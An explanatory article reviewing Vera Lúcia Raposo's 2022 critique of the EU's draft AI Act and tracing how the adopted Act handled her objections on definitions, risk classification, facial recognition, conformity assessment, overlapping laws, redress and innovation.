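# Vera Lúcia Raposo's 2022 critique of the European Union's draft AI Act

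## The 2021 proposal and the article that examined it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the version that the EU's legislators adopted, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024. Lawyers debated the proposal in the intervening years, and one of the earlier contributions was "Ex machina: preliminary critical assessment of the European Draft Act on artificial intelligence" by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, published in March 2022 in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* (volume 30, issue 1, pages 88–109). Her article concerns the 2021 proposal (the draft Act), which differs in many places from the law now in force (the AI Act).

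According to the abstract, Raposo's conclusions are mostly unfavourable. She finds the draft incomplete and uncertain in scope, expects it to clash with other EU law, and thinks it may hold back some innovation in Europe. There is some tension between these complaints, because filling gaps in a law usually means adding rules, while easing a burden on innovation usually means removing some. Both can be valid if a law is burdensome and still protects people badly, which is roughly the view Raposo takes in her later writing.

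Raposo works on health law and digital law. When she first wrote about the draft, in 2021, she held posts at the University of Macau and the University of Coimbra. By October 2022 she had moved to Nova School of Law in Lisbon. Her health-law work influences her examples. Whenever she writes about the number of laws a developer must obey at once, she cites the EU's rules on medical devices, which a device containing AI must satisfy in addition to any law on AI.

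### Four statements of her view

Raposo gave her opinion of the draft at least four times. The first was a 2021 post, *May I have some artificial intelligence with my human rights?*, on an EU law blog at King's College London. In it she described the main parts of the draft, raised doubts, and left open whether the Commission had struck a fair balance between innovation and human rights. The article followed in March 2022.

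On 26 October 2022, Raposo gave a webinar for the University of Oslo's law faculty. The university's published summary is blunter than the blog post. It lists six possible drawbacks, including imprecise risk levels and a setback for European innovation, and ends by suggesting that the EU might have created a new problem instead of a solution.

*Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Rights and Technological Development*, the last of the four, is a short commentary from Raposo's time in Lisbon. It is undated, but she expects the final law "at the end of 2023", so she wrote it during the negotiations. It is the angriest of the four but also has the clearest praise. She writes that the EU seems determined to create "another megalomaniac law", and in the next sentence calls a legal framework for AI "an absolute need" and the draft "a meritorious effort".

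This account of Raposo's views is based on the full text of the blog post and the commentary, the abstract of the article, and the summary of the webinar. In the full 22-page article, she may well qualify points that she states bluntly in the shorter texts.

### How the draft Act worked

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to. For the draft Act, the European Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures for the establishment and functioning of the internal market. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* states that some member states were already considering national rules on AI, and that differing national rules would fragment the market and leave companies unsure which rules applied to them. A second legal basis, Article 16 on personal data, supported only a few provisions, chiefly the limits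 on police use of biometric identification.

The Commission wanted the draft to protect fundamental rights, but it used the tools of product law, the same ones the EU uses for toys and machinery. A product must meet certain requirements and be checked against them before sale, and inspectors watch the market afterwards. The Commission also chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national legislation. Under the first recital (one of the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law), member states could not further restrict the development, marketing or use of AI unless the regulation explicitly let them.

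The Commission set out its ideas in a White Paper, a policy document that presents options, and received 1,215 contributions to the public consultation that followed. Most respondents favoured rules graded by risk over blanket regulation. The Commission then compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk. It chose "option 3+", which combined binding requirements for high-risk systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the others. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews its impact assessments, at first gave a negative opinion. The Board approved a revised assessment on 21 March 2021, a month before the Commission published the proposal.

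The draft covered software developed with one or more of the techniques in its Annex I, such as machine learning, that could produce "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans. The Commission could update the list itself. Most duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Some fell on the user, meaning a person or body using the system professionally (now called a "deployer" in the AI Act). The rules also applied to companies outside the EU if people in the EU used their systems' output. The draft excluded purely military systems.

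**Banned practices.** Article 5 prohibited four uses of AI outright, because the Commission considered their risk unacceptable:

- subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm;
- the exploitation of a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, with the same condition of harm;
- social scoring by public authorities, where a rating of someone's trustworthiness leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or unrelated to the setting the data came from;
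- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, for example live facial recognition in a street or a shopping centre.

The harm requirement kept the first two bans narrow. The Commission believed that data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other kinds of manipulation of adults.

The last ban had exceptions. Police could use live identification to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed offences that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A member state first had to pass a law permitting such use. Police then needed authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent authority, who had to be satisfied that it was necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases, police could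 start first and request authorisation during or after the use.

Most of the draft concerned high-risk systems, which could go on the market only if they met strict requirements. A system could qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The first route relied on existing product law. The AI had to be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex II, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices. That law also had to require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The draft would not have applied directly to cars and aircraft, which have an older style of regulation, but the EU was to take its requirements into account when it next wrote rules for those sectors.

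The second route was Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Classification depended on the system's intended purpose. The same ranking software might be high-risk if an employer used it to sort job applicants, but not if a shop used it to sort shoes. The Commission could later add uses to Annex III, but only within its eight existing areas and only if they posed at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

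Whichever route a system took, its provider had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and security. The routes differed in the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets these requirements. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, includes exam-scoring software and an AI safety component in a surgical robot among its high-risk examples. The company selling the exam software would carry out the check internally and enter the system in a public EU database before selling it, without having to submit it to an outside body. The surgical robot component would go to the outside assessors that medical device law already requires, and they would check the AI requirements in the same procedure.

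Raposo's blog post describes the assessment of high-risk AI as the work of a third party, without distinguishing third-party assessment from self-assessment. This is correct for products, but among the uses in Annex III, the European Commission planned third-party assessment only for remote biometric identification. It defended self-assessment for the others by arguing that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. After sale, providers had to keep monitoring their systems and report serious incidents, and a substantial modification required a new assessment.

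A third set of rules imposed transparency duties, mostly to address deception. People had to be told when they were dealing with a machine such as a chatbot, or when a system was reading their emotions or using biometric data to sort them into categories. Anyone using AI to make a deepfake (image, audio or video content that could pass for authentic) had to disclose that it was artificial, with exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement and freedom of expression. These duties could apply in addition to the high-risk requirements.

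According to Parliament's summary, the vast majority of AI systems, such as video games and spam filters, fall outside the draft's other risk categories. The draft imposed no obligations on these systems, but encouraged their providers to draw up codes of conduct and follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

National authorities would enforce the rules, and a new European Artificial Intelligence Board would coordinate them. The main measure to help developers was the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following a plan agreed beforehand.

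### Three levels of risk, or four

In the abstract, Raposo writes that the draft has "three (eventually four)" levels of risk. The hesitation is reasonable, because the European Commission counted the levels in two ways. In the memorandum, it distinguished unacceptable risk, high risk, and "low or minimal risk". The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a web page dated the same day as the draft, lists four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

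The disagreement over the number of risk levels is about where to put chatbots and deepfakes. Unlike spam filters, they carry a legal duty, but it is far lighter than anything in the high-risk part. Giving them their own level ("limited") makes four levels. In her blog post, Raposo counted three because she kept them in a single low-risk category, for which the draft demanded transparency "in some cases".

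"Eventually" probably means "possibly" here, not "later", so the count in the abstract is three levels, or possibly four. Raposo also publishes in Portuguese, where *eventualmente* means "possibly", and she seems to use the English word that way elsewhere, as when she writes in the commentary of "simultaneous and eventually conflicting demands". The number made no legal difference, because the proposal's articles attached duties to particular practices and systems. A chatbot provider owed the same disclosure under either count.

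### From White Paper to adoption

- 19 February 2020: the Commission publishes its White Paper on AI.
- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the draft Act.
- 29 November 2021: the presidency of the Council of the European Union, in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), sends member states a compromise text.
- March 2022: Raposo's article appears.
- 13 February 2024: two committees of the European Parliament confirm the agreed text, according to *Defining the Future*.
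- 13 March 2024: the full Parliament approves it, as Séneca (2024) reported in *Europa força regras para a IA. Mas há quem escolha outro caminho*.
- May 2024: the Council formally adopts it, a date given in *Legal and ethical implications of AI-based crowd analysis*.
- 13 June 2024: the date that the final Regulation bears, as recorded in Better Regulation's *Proposal for a Regulation (EU) 2024/... of the European Parliament* (2024).

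## Objections to the definition of AI, the risk categories and the scope

Four of Raposo's objections concern what the draft Act covered and how it sorted AI systems by risk. Her objection that the risk levels were imprecise comes from the summary of her Oslo webinar. The other three are in her 2021 blog post, some of them covered in only a sentence or two.

### A definition meant to last

Article 3(1) of the draft tied the definition of AI to three groups of techniques listed in Annex I: machine learning, including deep learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

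Raposo observes that the Commission presented this definition as broad enough to cover future developments. She argues that the technology moves so fast that the definition would become outdated anyway.

The Commission had foreseen this difficulty and, in Recital 6, called for a definition that was clear but could accommodate new technology (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2021)206*). It was to keep the list of techniques current through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation it adopts under powers given by the main law. Updating the list would therefore not have required a new law. That power did not cover the rest of the definition, including the requirement that humans set the software's objectives.

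Ireland had the opposite worry. In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a compilation of comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, it feared the definition was so broad that it could capture ordinary automated processes. Later events support Ireland's concern better than Raposo's, because the large language models behind today's chatbots are built with deep learning, which Annex I already named.

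The legislators dropped the list anyway. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs.

This wording should stay current longer because it names no technique, but it is also harder to apply. It sets no minimum level of autonomy, and the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so it distinguishes AI from other software mostly by the verb "infers". The Commission can interpret the definition but can no longer amend any part of it.

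In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that break the definition into seven elements and give examples of software that falls outside it, such as programs that only sort or filter data, a chess program based on classical heuristics, and forecasts that simply use a historical average. Some of these would probably have counted as AI under the draft, since Annex I listed statistical and search methods without qualification. Raposo was right that a list of techniques was a poor basis for a lasting definition, but in 2021 the list's breadth was a more immediate problem than the risk that it would become outdated.

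### How precise are the risk levels?

In the blog post, Raposo points out that the high-risk label depends on a system's purpose as well as the task it performs. This reading is correct, and the draft's approach is well justified, because a law that classified technologies regardless of their use would burden harmless applications along with dangerous ones. The draft defines "intended purpose" by reference to the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider therefore knows its system's legal purpose, but may not know whether that purpose is on the high-risk list.

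appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tested this on real examples. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, worked with several partner companies to classify 106 systems from a public library. The systems covered ten business functions, from purchasing to legal work. It judged 19 of them (18%) high-risk and 44 (42%) low-risk, and thought that one might be prohibited. For the other 42 (40%), it could not tell whether they were high-risk.

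The doubt was concentrated in certain functions. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Often a few words caused the doubt. For example, Annex III covered AI that allocates tasks to workers, and appliedAI could not tell where to draw the line between allocating a task and recommending one. It was also unsure whether a company legally required to look for money laundering was acting "on behalf of" a public authority.

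These figures probably overstate how vague the draft was. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, whose *Risk Classification Database* holds the 2023 data, acknowledges that some results were unclear partly because it lacked information about the systems. It also considered amendments from the Parliament and the Council, not just the Commission's text. After discussions with European institutions, it reported that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk. Even so, its results are consistent with a high-risk share of 18% to 58%, above the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%.

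Some of the uncertainty remained after the law was final. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, classified 628 German AI start-ups under the adopted Act, using a language model and human reviewers. It could not classify 69 of them (11%). Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The fall from 40% to 11% does not prove that the law became clearer, because the samples and methods were so different. The institute's borderline cases show how much the classification depends on purpose. Software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but can easily become high-risk if it relies on characteristics of the employees.

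Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people cope with such questions. They built a web tool that turned the Act's rules into a series of questions, and 78 employees of one large company tried it, 11 of them under observation. The employees struggled with the legal definitions and the scope of the law, but explanations and practical examples helped significantly. Although the evidence comes from a single company, it suggests that good guidance could remove part of the imprecision without changing the law.

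The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, as Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which is not binding, gives examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk, both for regulated products and for the uses in Annex III. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the date for the final version, which does not appear to have come out by early December.

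Annex III lists the uses that legislators decided in advance are high-risk, so guidance cannot solve every problem with it. A fixed list is easier to apply than a separate assessment of every system, but it can include systems that pose little risk and omit others that could cause harm. A tool that only finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of the sector it is used in, and its provider then has to show that an exemption applies. A health app that does not legally qualify as a medical device may not have to meet the high-risk requirements, even if its errors could hurt patients. The draft allowed the Commission only to add uses to Annex III, while the final Act also allows it to modify and remove them.

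Where the Act does require case-by-case risk assessment, it offers no method. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, report that no specific method of calculation has appeared, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. The simplest candidate is expected risk, Σ P(E) × s(E), which multiplies the probability of each possible harm E by its severity and adds up the results.

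The answer depends on choices the Act leaves open. A single social media post is very unlikely to harm a reader's mental health, but over a year, at least one post is quite likely to harm a reader. A provider could report either probability. The formula can also give a low score to an extremely severe but very improbable harm, although the Act bans some practices regardless of how probable the harm is.

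Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers could exploit this freedom, a practice they call "risk hacking". For example, a provider could collect very little data, observe no harm, and put the probability of harm at zero. They still think risk to fundamental rights can be quantified, and suggest assessing severity first and giving probability a secondary role. Their criticism affects only part of the classification scheme, since a list determines whether most systems are high-risk, without any calculation. It matters mainly when a provider claims an exemption, when the Commission updates Annex III, and when the provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks.

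### Correcting a wrong classification

Raposo also complained that the draft did not clearly define what would happen if someone classified a system wrongly. She wanted a correction mechanism and found none in the draft.

Raposo was right that no article in the draft dealt specifically with misclassification, but national market surveillance authorities, which she mentions elsewhere in the post, would have had some power to act on it. Under Article 65, if an authority had sufficient reason to think that an AI system posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it could evaluate the system and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 68 let authorities act on formal failings, such as a missing CE marking, which shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements. A provider that wrongly treated its system as low-risk would normally not have affixed one. The authority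 would still have had to establish that the system was high-risk, and the draft set out no procedure for that.

The final Act made such a mechanism more necessary, because it gave providers a new decision to make. Under the draft, every system intended for a use in Annex III was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

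- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or performance at work. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. Under Article 6(4), it must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and show the documentation to the authorities on request. The text adopted in 2024 also required the provider to register the system in the EU database.

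Article 80 contains the kind of procedure Raposo had asked for. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider wrongly claimed the exemption, it evaluates the classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the requirements and can fine the provider for failing to do so. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements also faces a fine.

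The procedure covers only exemptions claimed under Article 6(3). If a provider believes that its system is not on the list, authorities have to rely on their general powers, much as they would have under the draft. The procedure also doesn't help a company that classifies its own system too strictly. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk category when in doubt, while Gasiola and colleagues expect providers to seek a lower one. Neither measured what companies do, and there has been little chance to find out. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027.

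### Live facial recognition

Raposo points out that the draft's ban on live identification by police in public spaces did not cover identification that is not live, police use outside public spaces, or use by other public bodies, companies and private individuals. She writes that critics "might argue" that many doors remain open. In the same passage she mentions the technology's potential value for crime control, so it is not clear that she wanted a wider ban.

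According to the recitals in EU Monitor, the Commission singled out live remote identification by the police because it can affect the private life of a large part of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance, and leave little opportunity to check a match before acting on it. Uses outside the ban were still regulated, since Annex III listed both live and delayed remote identification as high-risk and data protection law continued to apply.

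The effect of these rules is easiest to see with a single program that compares faces on camera with a database of stored faces.

The draft banned the police from using live biometric identification in public places, such as a town square, unless it served one of the permitted aims, such as finding a suspect in a listed offence. The draft took its list of 32 offences from the law on the European arrest warrant, and Raposo noted that it included corruption, fraud and helping people to enter a country illegally. The final Act has a shorter list that omits these three, and the offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. The police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, and must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. In an emergency they can start without authorisation, but they must request it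 within 24 hours, and if the request fails they must stop and delete the data.

The draft's ban would not have applied if detectives ran the same program the next day on recorded footage from the square. The program still had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but the draft did not require the police to obtain authorisation. Under Article 26(10) of the final Act, police who use such a system to search for a suspect or a convicted person must obtain authorisation in advance or request it within 48 hours. They do not need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exception is considerable because identifying an unknown face on a recording is an obvious use for the program. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one, or a missing person.

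The police cannot avoid the stricter rules on real-time identification by waiting a few minutes. The draft's recitals ruled out evasion through minor delays, and the final definition, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, includes "limited short delays".

Finally, suppose a shop uses the program live to spot known shoplifters. Under the draft, a shop normally counted as a publicly accessible space, so the ban would have applied to police using the program there, but not to the shopkeeper. The same is true under the final Act, unless the shop is acting on behalf of the police. The program is still high-risk, and data protection law may well prohibit the shop from using it. That law generally forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, and a shop would find it hard to get consent from everyone who walks in.

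The final Act does restrict private companies in one related way, by banning anyone from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. This ban and the one on live police use have applied since 2 February 2025, while the new rules on recorded footage will apply only when the other high-risk obligations do. The legislators have narrowed the gap for recorded footage on paper, but the gap for private companies largely remains.

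### What the draft left out

In her blog post, Raposo does not mention the draft's most important omission, which was the lack of rules for general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Such a model has no single intended purpose, so the draft's classification system did not suit it. A company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have been the provider of a high-risk system, and would have had to meet the requirements even if the model's developer had not given it the information it needed.

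Before Raposo's article appeared, the Council presidency's compromise text of November 2021 had included an article on general-purpose AI, under which placing such a system on the market would not by itself make it subject to the law. ChatGPT's release a year later made the question of how to treat these systems much more pressing.

Raposo observed that the high-risk label depended on a system's purpose, but she did not ask what would happen to a system with many purposes. She called the draft incomplete in her article's abstract, though that word is too general to show that she had this gap in mind.

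The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The chapter covers large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, and regulates them according to their capabilities. Providers generally have to document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

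The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Computation is an imperfect measure of danger because a model trained with less can be just as capable. The Commission can change the threshold through delegated acts, the method it had planned to use for the list of AI techniques.

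The chapter does not settle how to classify the products that companies build on these models. The appliedAI Institute for Europe points out that the Act assumes one intended purpose for each use, and has asked the Commission to explain how this applies to systems with several purposes.

In other respects, the final Act covers less than the draft did. The draft excluded purely military systems. The final text, as given by Osborne Clarke, also excludes AI used exclusively for national security and systems developed solely for scientific research. It exempts free and open-source systems too, unless they are high-risk or subject to the Act's bans or transparency duties.

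## Objections on compliance, overlapping laws, redress and innovation

Raposo's other four objections are about how the law would work in practice. She doubted the checks on high-risk systems, expected the draft to overlap with other EU laws, thought people harmed by AI would struggle to get redress, and worried about the effect on European innovation. The EU has since adopted the AI Act and amended it through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

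### Who checks a high-risk system

According to the University of Oslo's summary, Raposo's 2022 webinar dealt with a conformity assessment that "has loopholes" and might protect people less than intended. The summary does not list the loopholes, but the largest was probably self-assessment, which the draft allowed for almost every use in Annex III. The exception was remote biometric identification, but even there Article 43 let providers assess their own systems if they had fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting a law) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they had to use a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority.

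A provider that assessed itself had to confirm that its quality management system complied with the law, check its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirm that its development process matched the documentation. It then signed a declaration of conformity and kept the file for ten years, but nobody else had to read it before the system went on sale.

In *How the EU could improve its proposal*, an article for the news site Science|Business, the Portuguese research group INESC argued that inventive providers would claim either that their systems were not high-risk or that they faced only a "relatively mild obligation of self-assessment". It thought self-regulation could be only one part of a stricter framework.

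The draft let market surveillance authorities inspect all of a provider's training data and, where necessary, its source code once a system was on sale. It also let the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law. But inspections deter careless providers only if authorities have the staff to carry them out. Raposo's suggestion was limited to the EU database of high-risk systems, where she wanted neutral bodies, not providers, to enter the information.

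The final Act still has providers assess the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III themselves, according to *Article 43*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. Point 1 now also covers emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric data, so more systems may need assessment by a notified body. The Omnibus did not change this division of work. Raposo's objection about assessment has had less effect on the law than any of her others.

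Raposo's blog post understates the draft's maximum fine. She gave it as €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover and compared it to the maximum under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under Article 71 of the draft, that was only the second-highest tier. Companies that engaged in a prohibited practice or broke the rules on data quality faced fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover, whichever was higher, so the draft's maximum was higher than the GDPR's.

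The final Act raises the highest maximum fine to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but reserves it for prohibited practices. Most other breaches, including those on data quality, carry a maximum of €15 million or 3%. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore faces at most €300,000 for an ordinary breach, compared with €20 million under the draft. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, except for prohibited practices.

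### One medical device, three laws

Medical technology is Raposo's usual example of a field where developers must obey several laws at once. A company that sells software to flag possible tumours in chest scans, for instance, must comply with the Medical Devices Regulation, the AI Act and, whenever it handles patients' data, the GDPR. The hospital that uses the software has its own duties under the AI Act and the GDPR.

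The AI Act overlaps most with the Medical Devices Regulation. Both require the manufacturer to manage risks, run a quality management system, write technical documentation, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The Commission had anticipated this, and under its draft the manufacturer would have gone through one assessment, signed one declaration covering both laws, and added AI monitoring to its existing plan. It would have reported an incident under the AI rules only if the incident breached fundamental rights, since medical device law already covered safety.

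The draft thus let the company use a single set of procedures to meet the requirements of both laws. The company's engineers and its notified body would still have needed to understand both laws and decide whether a risk analysis written for one was good enough for the other.

The GDPR raises a different problem because its aims can conflict with those of the AI Act. The company needs data on patients' ethnicity to find out whether the software misses more tumours in some ethnic groups. The GDPR generally forbids processing such data, along with health data, unless an exception applies. The draft AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed the data to detect and correct bias.

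The Omnibus extended this exception to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk, so the hospital can now run such tests too. It must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, it may not pass the data on, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias. This removes the direct conflict but adds more conditions to comply with. A weaker tension remains because the AI Act requires representative training data, while the GDPR limits companies to the personal data they need.

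Impact assessments sometimes overlap as well. The hospital will usually need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but only for systems listed in Annex III. Tumour-detection software is normally not listed there and is high-risk because it is a medical device. If the software also decided which emergency patients to treat first, Annex III would cover it, and a public hospital would need both assessments. Since the Omnibus, the hospital can refer in one assessment to the relevant parts of the other.

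The European Parliament and Council maintain in the Omnibus that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. In a later recital they accept that the Act might overlap with machinery law, and they moved machinery almost entirely out of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Medical devices did not get the same treatment. For these and the other products still covered, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. It must also publish guidelines on avoiding duplication by 1 August 2027. Raposo was right about the overlap, and legislators have responded, but the maker of the tumour software does not yet know which of its duties will be limited.

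### What an injured person can do

Raposo wrote in her blog post that "no accountability mechanisms are in place" and that people harmed by AI "can barely obtain redress". The first claim is too strong, since the draft provided for inspections and large fines. The second is fair, because the draft gave affected people no right to complain to an authority or claim compensation. The European Parliament reported in a briefing on the draft that stakeholders and experts also wanted stronger redress.

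The Commission had deliberately left liability out of the draft Act. Its memorandum referred to separate initiatives on liability for new technologies, and Raposo mentioned an expert report and a parliamentary resolution that supported the same approach. In the meantime, victims could rely on national liability law, the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, and the GDPR's right to compensation if someone had processed their data unlawfully. Their main difficulty was proving their case, because someone suing over a faulty AI system usually has to show what went wrong inside it, and the company holds the evidence.

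The Commission tried to solve this with two proposals in September 2022. The first, the AI Liability Directive, concerned claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

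The second proposal became the Product Liability Directive of 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, without proof of fault. Courts can order disclosure. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the case is too complex for them to prove it. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it has not yet been possible to test it.

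The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A patient whose tumour the software missed could use it if the software was defective and the delay made the illness worse. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national liability rules. The directive that the Commission withdrew would have helped the applicant more.

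The AI Act now contains two rights that the draft lacked. One of them, in Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or any money. Recital 170, in Springlex's online edition, justifies this by stating that existing law already provides effective remedies, which is close to the opposite of Raposo's view.

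Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. According to a 2025 business manual from the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

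This right helps the job applicant but usually not the patient, since it applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may also have limited practical effect because the GDPR already has an equivalent right for automated decisions. Article 86 may still add something where a human makes the final decision with the help of AI, because the GDPR's rule covers only fully automated decisions.

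Redress has therefore improved piecemeal since 2021. The new laws give the patient a stronger claim for compensation and the applicant a better chance of finding out what happened, but neither person gets both benefits.

### Do the rules cost too much or protect too little?

The first of the two parts of Raposo's argument about innovation concerns the number of rules. In 2021 she guessed that European developers would face so many requirements, from the draft and other laws, that AI in Europe "will become a scientific topic, not a real industry". She also doubted that the EU could catch up with China. Kosma Złotowski, a member of the European Parliament, expressed a similar worry about China and the United States in his foreword to the European Conservatives and Reformists Group's *An Analysis of the Selected Aspects of the Draft Artificial Intelligence Act*.

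In her later commentary, Raposo also compares the AI Act with the GDPR, which she says regulates in more detail than any law elsewhere, yet came "at a huge cost for innovation" and still protects individual rights imperfectly. She feared that the AI Act would be a similar "hyper-regulation", with excessive bureaucracy and heavy sanctions. She objects that companies may pay heavily for protection people never receive, not that rights matter less than business.

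Raposo called regulatory sandboxes the draft's most promising measure for innovation, but asked whether their conditions were too strict and did not say which ones. Apart from measures for smaller providers, she found little else in the draft to encourage innovation. Her doubt about sandboxes is reasonable, because a sandbox can help a company understand the law, but the company still has to meet every requirement when it starts selling. Under the final Act, participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from administrative fines, but they remain liable for any damage they cause.

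Other scholars thought the draft too weak. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that some of its provisions might largely fail to achieve their goals, and were concerned about enforcement. Private organisations would write the harmonised standards that supplied much of the law's content, and companies have far more resources to take part in that process than civil society does. They also feared that the draft would block legitimate national policy. It covered nearly all AI but imposed duties on only a small part of it, so EU law might forbid member states from regulating the rest.

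Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung reached a similar conclusion about the adopted Act in a 2025 chapter for a Cambridge handbook on AI law. They argue that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers themselves, without adequate oversight or redress, and may deliver much less protection than it promises.

Raposo also complained of loopholes and poor redress, but she and these critics disagree about the remedy. If the law protects people badly because companies check themselves and authorities are weak, it needs more outside control, which costs money. But if the problem is that its many detailed rules produce paperwork instead of safety, removing rules might reduce protection only slightly. The cause may differ from one duty to the next, and neither side had data on this when the law was still a draft.

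The available cost estimates are inconclusive. In its memorandum, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or between 5% and 9% of the system's price in total. A small company that first had to build a quality management system would pay far more than this average.

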